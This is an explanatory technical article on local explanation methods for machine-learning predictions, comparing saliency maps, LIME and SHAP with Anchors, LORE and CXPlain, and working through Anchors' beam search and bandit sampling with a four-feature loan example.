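# Anchors, LORE and causal explanation models as alternatives to saliency maps

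## What is a saliency map, and why look for something else?

A saliency map explains one prediction by a machine-learning model by scoring how important each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) was to that prediction. The scores usually appear as a heat map over a photograph or as a bar chart for a row of a table.

Three methods from 2018 and 2019 explain single predictions in other ways. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces the scores with a short rule under which the model almost always makes the same prediction. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) proposes LORE, which returns a rule along with changes to the input that would reverse the decision. *CXPlain* (2019) keeps the scores but trains a second model to predict them.

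All three methods treat the model as a black box, querying it for outputs without inspecting its workings. The instance is the single input whose prediction is being explained. The explanation is local, meaning it covers only the model's behaviour around that instance. The hope, which Guidotti and colleagues state explicitly, is that a decision boundary may be simple near one point, however complex it is overall. To examine the model's behaviour there, a method perturbs the instance by altering some features and keeping the others, then queries the black box again and compares the outputs. The rule for generating the altered versions is called the perturbation distribution.

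### How the scores come about

Gradient maps need access to the inside of the model, usually a neural network. The gradient measures how much the output would change for a tiny change in each input, and the simplest map shows this gradient directly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the main variants. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the instance, then multiply the average by the difference between the instance and the baseline. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the input. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, which makes the map crisper. Grad-CAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, so its map is coarser.

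LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs only the black box's outputs. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) switch off random parts of the instance, by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, and run the black box on each altered version. They then fit a linear model to the outputs, giving a sample at distance d from the instance a weight of exp(−d²/σ²), so that closer samples count for more. The parameter σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. The linear model keeps a limited number of features, and their coefficients are the scores. A simple model fitted to imitate the black box is called a surrogate, and its fidelity is how often it agrees with the black box on a stated set of inputs. With 5,000 samples, LIME explained a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. For the Inception image classifier,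 it took about ten minutes.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Features are added one at a time, starting with none, and feature i's score is the change in output when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. With n features, this is the sum of f(T with i) − f(T) over every set T of other features, weighted by |T|!(n − |T| − 1)!/n!. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on these values, using the model's expected output when the values of absent features are unknown. They proved that no other additive scores have three properties: the scores and a base value sum to the output, missing features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that its contribution grows or stays the same.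 Exact calculation is slow because the number of sets doubles with each added feature, so they estimate the values with a weighted regression like LIME's, but with different weights.

### A loan model with four inputs

Suppose a lender approves a loan if the applicant has a job (J) and either savings (S) or no debt (D). The lender also records residence (L), which doesn't affect the decision. Each feature is 1 if the applicant has it and 0 otherwise, so D = 1 means the applicant has no debt. One applicant has all four features, so the lender approves the loan.

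The Shapley scores are calculated by setting absent features to 0 and adding J, S and D in each of the six possible orders. Adding J changes refusal to approval in the four orders where it comes second or last. Savings (S) do so in the order J, S, D, and freedom from debt (D) does so in the order J, D, S. Adding L never changes the decision. The scores are therefore 2/3 for J, 1/6 for S, 1/6 for D and 0 for L.

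A gradient needs a smooth function, so we use the polynomial J(S + D − SD), which equals the lender's rule whenever the inputs are 0 or 1. For this applicant, the gradient is 1 for J and 0 for everything else, because when S is 1, a small change in D has no effect, and vice versa. Integrated gradients were designed to address this kind of flattening. From a baseline of zeros, they give 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0, which match the Shapley scores. A linear fit like LIME's, with all combinations weighted equally to simplify the arithmetic, has slopes of 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 0.

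Each list has the job at the top, which is sensible. But an applicant might want to know which features would have been enough, and none of these lists shows that. A job with savings is enough, and so is a job with no debt, but a job alone is not. A set of features is sufficient if holding them at their present values keeps the prediction the same, either always or with a stated probability, whatever values the other features take.

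Even a careful reader cannot tell from the scores whether a feature is sufficient for the decision. Another lender might approve anyone with a job, and also anyone with both savings and no debt. For the same applicant, J tips the decision in the four orders where it comes first or second, and S and D each tip it in one. The Shapley scores are again 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0, but for this lender the job alone is sufficient.

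A rule can separate the two. The precision of a rule is the share of perturbed inputs satisfying it that get the same prediction as the instance. Its coverage is the share of inputs to which it applies. If the perturbation distribution sets each feature to 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss, the figures are these:

| Features held at 1 | Coverage | Precision for "J and (S or D)" | Precision for "J or (S and D)" |
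|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| J | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| J, S | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| S, D | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

An anchor is a rule that is true of the instance and whose precision reaches a chosen level. Ribeiro and colleagues use 0.95 in their examples. At that level, "has a job" is an anchor for the second lender but not for the first.

A linear surrogate's full equation includes a constant as well as slopes, but a saliency map shows only the slopes. For the first lender, the equation is −1/4 + 3/4 J + 1/4 S + 1/4 D. If values above 1/2 count as approval, it agrees with the lender on every combination, a fidelity of 100%. A reader could work out from it that J alone yields only 1/2, while J with S yields 3/4. The second lender's equation has the same slopes, but its constant is 0 instead of −1/4.

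*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a related mismatch in general terms. Ideally, the scores of any group of features would sum to the change in output from removing that group. Removing the applicant's savings changes nothing, though S scores 1/6. Removing savings and freedom from debt together turns approval into refusal, a change of 1, though their scores sum to 1/3. The paper proves that, for the methods it examines, including integrated gradients, the sums equal the change in output for groups of every size only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task.

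### Where a linear explanation applies

Even a surrogate that fits well near the instance doesn't indicate where it stops being accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a neural network that classifies the sentiment of sentences. For "This movie is not bad", LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight, which is correct locally. But someone who applies that weight to a sentence containing "not good" will wrongly expect "not" to push the prediction towards positive. The anchor for the original sentence is the pair of words "not" and "bad". The model almost always predicts positive when both are present, and the reader knows that the rule doesn't apply if either is missing.

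The complaint comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, the inventors of LIME, who had conceded part of it in 2016. They wrote that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the instance, it may have no faithful linear explanation, and they suggested reporting an estimate of how well the surrogate fits. That would help, but readers would still have to guess how far from the instance the explanation applies. Sampling adds another difficulty. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty, none of which appear in the usual bar chart. User studies are needed to test whether people predict a model's output better from rules.

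### Maps that barely change when the weights do

A more basic worry about gradient maps is that they may not depend on the model at all. Some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model or training. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for this problem. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the output layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. If a map explains what the model has learned, it should change a great deal in both tests.

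Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same across the architectures and datasets however many layers were random. Integrated gradients gave mixed results. With several blocks of the network randomised, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores became scrambled almost at once, and when the ranking included signs, its correlation with the original fell to zero.

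Several replies narrow the result. An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, had claimed that trained and untrained networks yield similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients against that claim in *A Note about*. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients give all of those pixels a score of exactly zero in any network, and these shared zeros raise the correlation between the two networks' explanations. Over the remaining pixels, the correlation drops to about 0.4, roughly what one gets by multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers. Sundararajan and Taly added that this did not establish that such maps are trustworthy. The two sides hardly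 differ on the numbers once the signs of the scores are kept, but it remains open what a person looking at the picture would notice.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of tasks. A digit on an empty background is the only thing in the image, so a map could reasonably highlight it whether the network is trained or random. They built tasks where the maps for trained and random networks should differ. In one, the network had to judge whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and in another it had to classify a pair of photographs of which only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, as did plain gradients, and highlighted the relevant object. They concluded that methods should pass the check, but that it may be too weak to choose between them.

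*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) sets out to explain why guided backpropagation does badly when weights are randomised, yet beats plain gradients and integrated gradients at finding the image regions whose blurring changes the prediction most. One reason is that gradient maps are noisy, and noise does very well in the randomisation test because two unrelated noise patterns do not resemble each other. The other is that the test scrambles the upper layers while leaving the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a stretch of lake in the image, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank both before and after the scrambling.

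So a near-identical map after randomisation is a reason for suspicion, but ranking methods by how much their maps change is of little use. Later results vary with the task, as one would expect from these replies. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tried that leave gradients unmodified during backpropagation respond to randomisation. But in *FedXCrop* (2026), which studies a crop disease classifier, SmoothGrad maps still had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the classifier layer was randomised, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) reports that integrated gradients did fairly well in a weather model. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the two checks necessary but not sufficient, since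 a method can pass both and still be useless for the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea beyond maps and recommends comparing interpretability findings of every kind with the same analysis of a randomised network.

### What attribution scores can reveal

Another criticism applies even to perfectly computed scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the output for the instance minus the average output over a baseline set of inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up one function per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and their advocates often cite such properties in their favour.

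Suppose a user wants to know how the model behaves near the instance, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower the output. The user must choose between two hypotheses using only the score. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each in the worst case over the models in question. The theorem shows that specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, so the user can do no better than by tossing a coin.

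The reason is easiest to see with a single feature, where completeness forces the score to equal f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. Changing f far from x can change that average without affecting the function's behaviour near x. A function that rises at x and one that falls at x can therefore have the same score, and that score can be any number. The proof requires that the feature vary continuously (or take more than a few values), that the baseline extend beyond the neighbourhood of x, and that the class of models be rich enough to include functions altered in this way, as neural networks are. The theorem does not cover the loan model, because its inputs are yes/no.

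Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem also arises outside worst cases. For the very simple models axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, they prove that under mild conditions on the baseline the score has the opposite sign to the true slope at x = 1 at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether scores show which way to change a feature and whether the output is sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed near chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. These experiments matter more for practice than the theorem does. The paper criticises one real use of such scores, a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an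 eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

They recommend choosing the question first and then querying the model about it directly. For a model with ten features and an output that cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect over 90% of the cases where a 5% change in a feature moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a machine-checked proof, describes another limit. When features carry overlapping information, they may rank differently in several equally good models, and no ranking can then be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. This matters most to someone who retrains a model and expects the explanation to stay the same.

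### How far the three methods depart from a map

Anchors departs furthest from feature scores. For the loan applicant, it would return a rule like "has a job and has savings", along with the rule's precision and coverage, but no score for any single feature. It estimates the precision by querying the black box on perturbed inputs. The rule explains only why the applicant was approved, and doesn't show what would have led to a refusal.

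LORE also returns conditions for a decision, and it adds counterfactual rules, which are conditions for the opposite decision chosen to require few changes. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a 22-year-old with no job and no car who is refused a loan of 10,000. The rule for the refusal is that the applicant is at most 25, has no job and wants more than 5,000. The counterfactual rules are to be over 25 and ask for at most 5,000, or to have a clerk's job and a car. LORE takes these rules from a decision tree fitted to the black box's answers, so it is still a surrogate method like LIME, though LIME fits a linear model instead of a tree. The rules are therefore reliable only to the extent that the tree reproduces the black box's decisions.

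*CXPlain* stays closest to the saliency map, because its output is one. It masks each input in turn, measures how much the black box's error grows, and trains a second model, the explainer, on many instances to predict these removal effects. The word "causal" in its name refers to these effects. Once trained, the explainer produces a map in a single pass without further queries to the black box. Training several explainers on resampled data also gives an interval for every score, which addresses the complaint about hidden uncertainty. The map still does not show the applicant which features would have been enough. Its scores are shares that sum to one, so the theorem on complete and linear methods does not cover them, though that is no evidence that they would do better in the same experiments.

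## How does Anchors find a rule that is enough for a prediction?

Among all the possible anchors for an instance, Anchors looks for the one with the highest coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues write the two requirements for an anchor A of the instance x as follows:

E_𝒟(z|A)[1(f(z) = f(x))] ≥ τ, and A(x) = 1.

Here f is the black box, and A(x) = 1 means that the rule A is true of x. 𝒟 is the perturbation distribution, and 𝒟(z|A) is that distribution restricted to perturbed inputs z that satisfy the rule. The indicator 1(f(z) = f(x)) equals 1 when z gets the same prediction as x and 0 otherwise. Its expected value over 𝒟(z|A) is the rule's precision, prec(A), and τ is the lowest precision the user will accept. Only the predicted label matters, so an approval with probability 0.51 counts as much as one with probability 0.99.

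A rule is a list of conditions joined by "and". Each condition keeps one feature at its current value or within its current range. These features can differ from the ones the model uses. For example, a sentiment classifier may turn a sentence into an unreadable vector of numbers, but the rule can still be about which words the sentence contains.

Computing a rule's precision exactly would require querying the black box on every perturbed input that satisfies the rule, which is rarely possible. Anchors instead estimates the precision from a sample and relaxes the requirement to P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ. A rule's precision is fixed, so the probability here comes from the random sampling. With δ = 0.05, a rule whose precision is below τ should pass the test at most 5% of the time.

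A rule that fixes every feature at its exact value always passes, because only the instance itself satisfies it, but it is useless for any other input. Anchors therefore maximises coverage, cov(A) = E_𝒟(z)[A(z)], among the rules that pass. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) described an earlier version, aLIME, which looked for the shortest rule with high precision and used length as a stand-in for the reader's effort. Shorter rules usually have higher coverage, since adding a condition can never raise it, but one rare condition can cover fewer inputs than two common ones together. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) reports that the default implementation for text still minimises length.

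### Adding one condition at a time

An instance with n features has 2ⁿ possible rules, which is 4,096 for a table with 12 columns and over a million for a sentence of 20 words. Anchors cannot test them all. It starts from the empty rule, which applies to every input, and forms one candidate per feature by requiring that feature to keep its present value. It estimates each candidate's precision, keeps the best one and adds another condition to it in the next round. This greedy version of the search stops when the best candidate's precision reaches τ.

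A greedy search cannot undo a poor early choice, and it returns the first anchor it reaches even if another has higher coverage. The full algorithm is a beam search, which carries the B best rules from each round into the next. It forms every candidate that adds one unused feature to one of these rules, and keeps the B most precise. If any of these reach τ, it compares their coverage with that of the best anchor so far and stores the one with the highest. Since adding conditions never raises coverage, it also discards any candidate whose coverage is no higher than the stored anchor's. The search ends when no candidates are left.

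Ribeiro and colleagues used τ = 0.95, B = 10 and δ = 0.05, with a tolerance ε of 0.1 for comparing candidates. Each explanation took from a few seconds to a few minutes. They did not analyse how sensitive the results are to these settings. Seldon's open-source library Alibi uses the same δ and ε, but its *anchor base* module defaults to a beam of 1, which makes the search greedy.

### Choosing between candidates with few queries

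Most of the computation goes into querying the black box. Anchors varies the number of queries per candidate rule, because a fixed number would waste some on clearly poor rules and be too few to separate rules of similar precision. It treats each round as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate rule is a slot machine, or arm. To pull an arm, the program draws a perturbed input that satisfies the rule and queries the black box. The payout is 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 otherwise, so an arm's average payout is the rule's precision. The goal is to identify the best arms in as few pulls as possible, not to maximize the total payout along the way.

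The algorithm it uses for this is KL-LUCB, from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. LUCB stands for lower and upper confidence bounds, and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q, the divergence is

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

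If a fraction p of n samples gets the original prediction, the confidence interval for the rule's precision contains every q for which n·d(p, q) ≤ β. A smaller δ or more candidates increases β, which widens the interval. Seldon's code compares candidates using β = ln c + ln(ln c), where c = 405.5·K·t^1.1/δ for K candidates at step t.

These intervals suit the task because they are narrow near 1, and good rules have precision close to 1. The 2016 version used Hoeffding bounds, which allow an error of √(β/2n) for any p. Suppose every sampled prediction agrees with the original and β = ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3, as in a single test at δ = 0.05. The KL lower bound then passes 0.95 after 59 samples, while the Hoeffding bound needs 600.

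At each step, KL-LUCB picks the candidate with the highest observed precision (the leader) and, from the rest, the one with the highest upper bound (the rival). It samples both again and updates their intervals until the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the leader's true precision is then within ε of the best candidate's. Weak candidates take few queries because they soon stop being the rival. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan found strong evidence that this kind of sampling works better than "racing", which samples all remaining candidates equally until they are eliminated. To choose a beam of B rules, KL-LUCB compares the weakest of the B leading candidates with the strongest of the rest.

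Even the best candidate is not an anchor if its precision falls short of τ. If τ lies between the rule's two bounds, Anchors keeps sampling until one of them crosses it. This takes many samples for a rule just above the threshold. When 96% of samples agree, the lower bound needs about 2,700 samples to pass 0.95, again with β ≈ 3. Seldon's code accepts a rule if the observed share is at least τ and the lower bound exceeds τ − 0.05, which takes only about 120 samples in the same case. This weakens the guarantee, so with τ at 0.95 the user can count only on a precision above 0.90.

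### Two anchors for one loan applicant

The lender who requires a job (J) and either savings (S) or no debt (D) is simple enough to follow the search by hand. The applicant again has all four features, including residence (L), and the perturbations are again independent coin tosses. The candidates with up to two conditions are:

| Conditions | Features held at 1 | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
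| 0 | none | 0.375 | 1 |
| 1 | J | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | S, or D | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | L | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 2 | J and S | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | J and D | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | J and L | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | S and D, or S and L, or D and L | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A greedy search must first establish that J is the best single condition. For simplicity, this example assumes that the observed shares equal the true ones and uses β = 14, which is about what Seldon's formula gives here. After 100 samples of each rule, the lower bound for J is 0.49 and the upper bound for S is 0.75, so the search can't choose yet. After 200 samples the bounds are 0.57 and 0.68, and the gap of 0.11 is just over the tolerance. After 300 they are 0.61 and 0.65. The gap of 0.04 is within the tolerance, so the search chooses J, although the two intervals still overlap a little.

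The rule "has a job" has a precision of only 0.75, so the search moves on to pairs of conditions. "Has a job and has savings" and "has a job and has no debt" each have a precision of 1 and cover a quarter of the inputs. A greedy search's choice between them depends on how the program orders ties.

A beam of ten has room for all four single conditions and all six pairs, so the bandit never has to eliminate any. Both anchors pass, and the search should return the one with the higher coverage. But the program only estimates coverage, by default from 10,000 perturbed inputs in Seldon's code. The difference between the two estimates varies around zero with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so two runs with different random seeds can return different anchors for the same applicant and model. Rules with three conditions cover only an eighth of the inputs, so the search discards them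 without any queries.

Both answers are correct but incomplete. An applicant who receives "has a job and has savings" does not learn that being free of debt would have worked as well as having savings. Exact ties are rare in real data, but a near tie has the same effect whenever the sampling error is larger than the true difference in coverage.

### Larger inputs

In a textbook chapter on the method, Goerke and Lang calculate that a search over p features can take up to p rounds, with up to B·p candidates in each, where B is the beam width. For an image cut into 50 patches and a beam width of ten, one round can have up to 500 candidates, each of which needs its own samples.

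The speed of the black box matters even more. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) timed the ordinary algorithm on several models. On census data, each explanation took 0.2 seconds for a small neural network and 8.5 seconds for a random forest. Explanations took 61 seconds per image for an image classifier and 513 seconds for one film review with the language model Llama 3 (8B). They used δ = 0.6, which they describe as the default, although the 2018 paper used 0.05. A smaller δ requires more samples, so it would presumably take longer.

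They also avoid starting each search from the empty rule. Their program stores half-finished rules from earlier searches, which have a precision of about 0.8. For a new input, it retrieves the rule of the most similar earlier input and replaces each condition with the closest match in the new input, so a rule about the word "best" might become a rule about "nice". The usual search then adds conditions until the rule reaches τ. For Llama, this cut the average time to 59 seconds. The anchors grew from 4.3 to 5.4 words on average, and their coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09.

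### How the program alters tables, sentences and images

For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the features in the rule and copy the others from a random row of a validation dataset. Anchors therefore needs some data as well as access to the black box. In their census model, the rule "no capital gain or loss, never married" was enough for a prediction of an income of at most $50,000. In a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be re-arrested, "male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married, and crime not against property" was enough for a prediction of re-arrest. They concluded that using this model for bail decisions would be unfair because race and gender are so prominent.

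A rule that fixed an income to the dollar would cover almost nobody, so the usual practice is to divide numerical columns into ranges and use "in the same range" as the condition. Goerke and Lang warn that careless ranges can blur the model's decision boundaries. If a boundary runs through a range, applicants within the same ranges get different predictions, and even a rule that fixes every column may fail to reach τ. If no rule reaches τ, Seldon's code returns the most precise candidate it has found, with a warning that it is not an anchor.

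The mix of cases in the data also affects the result. Suppose 99% of loan applicants have a job, 90% have savings and 90% have no debt, all independently. The lender approves 98% of them, so the empty rule has a precision of 0.98. It is a valid anchor for every approval but explains none of them. Empty anchors are typical of very imbalanced datasets, according to Alibi's documentation. Goerke and Lang faced imbalance in cervical cancer data, where healthy patients far outnumber the others. They got informative rules by drawing the perturbations from a subset with a majority of cancer cases. But coverage is then a share of that subset, so a high value no longer means that the rule applies to many patients.

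Anchors perturbs a text by keeping the words in the rule and replacing some of the others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar meanings. The new sentence is usually coherent. Alibi also lets the user replace words with a token for "unknown", or have a language model such as BERT fill the gaps. The language model can fill all the gaps at once, independently, or one at a time, which takes longer but lets each new word depend on the previous ones.

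When a system that answers questions about photographs was asked what animal was featured in a picture, it answered "dog". The anchor for that answer was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" to perturbed versions of the question, such as "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?", so for this photograph it was largely ignoring the rest of the question, even though its original answer looked sensible.

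Images have too many pixels to treat one by one, so the program first divides them into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It keeps the patches in the rule and covers the rest with parts of another image. Alibi can instead fill each covered patch with its average colour. In the 2016 paper, an anchor for a picture of a zebra left out the head and some of the legs, and the Inception classifier still predicted "zebra" about 95% of the time when other images filled the rest. The composites look nothing like real photographs, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

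Coverage has little meaning for images. Goerke and Lang point out that there is no obvious way to tell whether a superpixel in one picture is also present in another. Coverage can therefore only be measured over altered versions of the same picture. If each superpixel is kept with probability 1/2, a rule with k superpixels has a coverage of 2⁻ᵏ, which depends only on the rule's length.

### Simulated users

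Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well the rules carry over to new cases using three tables: census data (adult), records of released prisoners (rcdv) and loans from the Lending Club website (lending), where the task was to predict late payment or default. For each table they trained a logistic regression, 400 gradient-boosted trees and a neural network with two layers of 50 units. They explained the model's prediction for every row in a validation set, then simulated a user applying each explanation to a separate test set.

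A simulated user with an anchor predicted the model's output only for the rows where the rule applied. Coverage here was the share of test rows for which the user made a prediction, and precision was the share of those predictions that were right. LIME explanations do not show where they apply, so the experiment used two simulated LIME users. The naive user applied the linear explanation to every row. The tuned user made a prediction only if the linear model's probability was above a threshold, which the experimenters set so that the precision matched that of anchors.

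| Data and model | Anchor precision (%) | Anchor coverage (%) | Naive LIME precision (%) | Tuned LIME coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult, logistic | 95.6 | 10.7 | 81.0 | 21.6 |
| adult, boosted trees | 96.2 | 9.7 | 81.0 | 20.2 |
| adult, neural network | 95.6 | 7.6 | 79.6 | 17.3 |
| rcdv, logistic | 95.8 | 6.8 | 76.6 | 17.3 |
| rcdv, boosted trees | 94.8 | 4.8 | 71.7 | 2.6 |
| rcdv, neural network | 93.4 | 1.1 | 65.7 | 1.5 |
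| lending, logistic | 99.7 | 28.6 | 80.2 | 12.2 |
| lending, boosted trees | 99.3 | 28.4 | 79.9 | 9.1 |
| lending, neural network | 96.7 | 16.6 | 77.0 | 5.4 |

Anchors had an average precision of 93.4% to 99.7%, compared with 65.7% to 81.0% for naive LIME. Two of the averages are slightly below the 95% required in the search, probably because the guarantee applies to perturbed rows, where the values in the columns outside the rule come from a random person, while in a real row those values are related to the columns in the rule.

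The comparison with naive LIME exaggerates the difference between the two methods, though, because the naive user predicts every row, including ones that are nothing like the instance, while the anchor user predicts only between 1.1% and 28.6% of rows. The tuned user is a fairer comparison. At equal precision, LIME covered more rows in five of the nine cases and anchors covered more in four, including all three lending models. So anchors do not, in general, cover more rows than linear explanations.

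The advantage of anchors is that the reader knows when an anchor applies and when it doesn't. The right threshold for LIME ranged from 67% to 91%, often with large differences between models trained on the same data, and the experimenters could find it only by looking at the test set, which a real user can't do. Real users may also apply rules less strictly than simulated ones, so Ribeiro and colleagues ran a study with 26 people as well.

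### A few rules for the whole model

Understanding the model as a whole, rather than one decision, requires reading several anchors. Picking them at random works poorly because many are narrow and some overlap. Ribeiro and colleagues adapted LIME's submodular pick procedure, which selects K anchors that together cover as many rows of the validation set as possible. It starts with the anchor that covers the most rows, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining rows.

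Coverage is submodular, which means that a rule adds less the more rules are already in the set. For the lender, the first pick would be "has no job", a rule for refusals that covers half of all inputs. The second is "has a job and has savings", which adds a quarter. "Has a job and has no debt" also covers a quarter, but half of those applicants have savings and are already covered, so it adds only an eighth. "Has no savings and has debt" adds the remaining eighth. A standard result for functions of this kind guarantees that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage possible with K rules.

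A random anchor for the boosted trees on the re-arrest data covers only 4.8% of test rows on average, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues report coverage of about 50% after ten explanations chosen by submodular pick. Ten rules of average breadth would cover 48% only if no two of them overlapped, so submodular pick helps by favouring broad rules as well as by avoiding repetition. Neither anchors nor LIME had a clear advantage with random explanations, but with submodular pick, anchors covered more than LIME at the same precision.

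In the 2016 paper, two rules were enough to cover 65% of the inputs with high precision for boosted trees on the census data, and 81% for a model predicting hospital readmission. The paper notes that these models behave simply over much of the input space, which favours rules.

### Long rules and conflicting rules

Anchors does worst near a decision boundary, where small changes to the instance reverse the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a married man from the census data, a blue-collar worker who finished high school and works at most 40 hours a week. The model predicts an income above $50,000 with a probability of only 0.57. The anchor needs nine conditions: his country, capital loss, race, relationship, marital status, age range, sex, education and occupation. Of the twelve columns, only his type of employer, capital gain and working hours can vary.

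A rule this long applies to few other people, and users learn little about the model from it except that the case is a close one. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be preferable here because it at least shows which features push the prediction in each direction, though users may still apply it too widely. Predictions of very rare classes can also lead to equally long rules.

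Two anchors can also contradict each other, as when a new applicant satisfies both an anchor for approval and an anchor for refusal. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely because each rule has high precision and submodular pick favours sets with little overlap. If it happens, they would alert the user, recommend a closer look and perhaps raise τ.

The argument from precision gives an exact bound when both rules use the same perturbation distribution. Any approved input that satisfies both rules is an exception to the refusal rule, and any refused one is an exception to the approval rule. If each rule has a precision of at least 0.95, the overlap can be no larger than 5% of the sum of their coverages. Two rules that each cover 10% of inputs can therefore conflict on at most 1% of inputs. This bound does not apply to sentences and images, because each instance has its own perturbation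 distribution and neither rule's precision estimates how accurate the rule is around the other instance.

Some outputs are harder to explain with a single rule. A translation system returns a whole sentence, so Ribeiro and colleagues explain one aspect of it at a time. For example, they explain why the Portuguese translation of "This is the question we must address" contains "Esta", the feminine form of "this". The anchor is "This", "is" and "question", which makes sense because the Portuguese word for "question" is feminine. For a model that assigns several labels to one input, they leave open whether to explain each label separately, which could overwhelm the reader, or all the labels together, which could make the rules long and unintuitive.

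## Are the rules that Anchors returns really sufficient and minimal?

Anchors searches for rules that are sufficient with high probability under a chosen perturbation distribution, rather than for every input that satisfies them. Even a sufficient rule may not be minimal, because the search's preference for high coverage doesn't guarantee that every condition is necessary.

Whether a rule counts as an anchor can depend on the perturbation distribution, as with the lender who requires a job (J) and either savings (S) or no debt (D). With coin-toss perturbations, "has a job" had a precision of 0.75, below the usual threshold of 0.95. Suppose instead that S and D each hold with probability 0.8, independently. Among applicants with a job, the lender now refuses only the 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% who have debt and no savings. The precision of "has a job" rises to 0.96, which makes it an anchor, although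 the lender's policy hasn't changed. The lender still refuses every applicant who has a job, debt and no savings, and these applicants can't tell from the rule that they are exceptions.

"Minimal" is ambiguous too. Take the other lender, who approves anyone with a job and also anyone with both savings and no debt. For an applicant with all four features, "has a job" and "has savings and no debt" are each sufficient for every input. Neither rule can lose a condition and stay sufficient, so both are subset-minimal. Only "has a job" is cardinality-minimal, meaning that no sufficient rule has fewer conditions. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) point out in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* that a model with d features can have one sufficient set of size 1 and another, also subset-minimal, of size d − 1.

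### Finding a rule with no exceptions

An abductive explanation, also called a "prime implicant" or "sufficient reason", is a subset-minimal set of the instance's feature values that guarantees the same prediction for every possible input sharing those values. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) compute such explanations by writing the model as logical constraints and passing them to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying the constraints or proves that none exist.

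The standard deletion procedure starts with all the instance's values fixed and frees one feature at a time. After each step, the solver searches for a counterexample, an input that keeps the remaining fixed values but gets a different prediction. If there is none, the feature stays free. Otherwise the procedure fixes it again.

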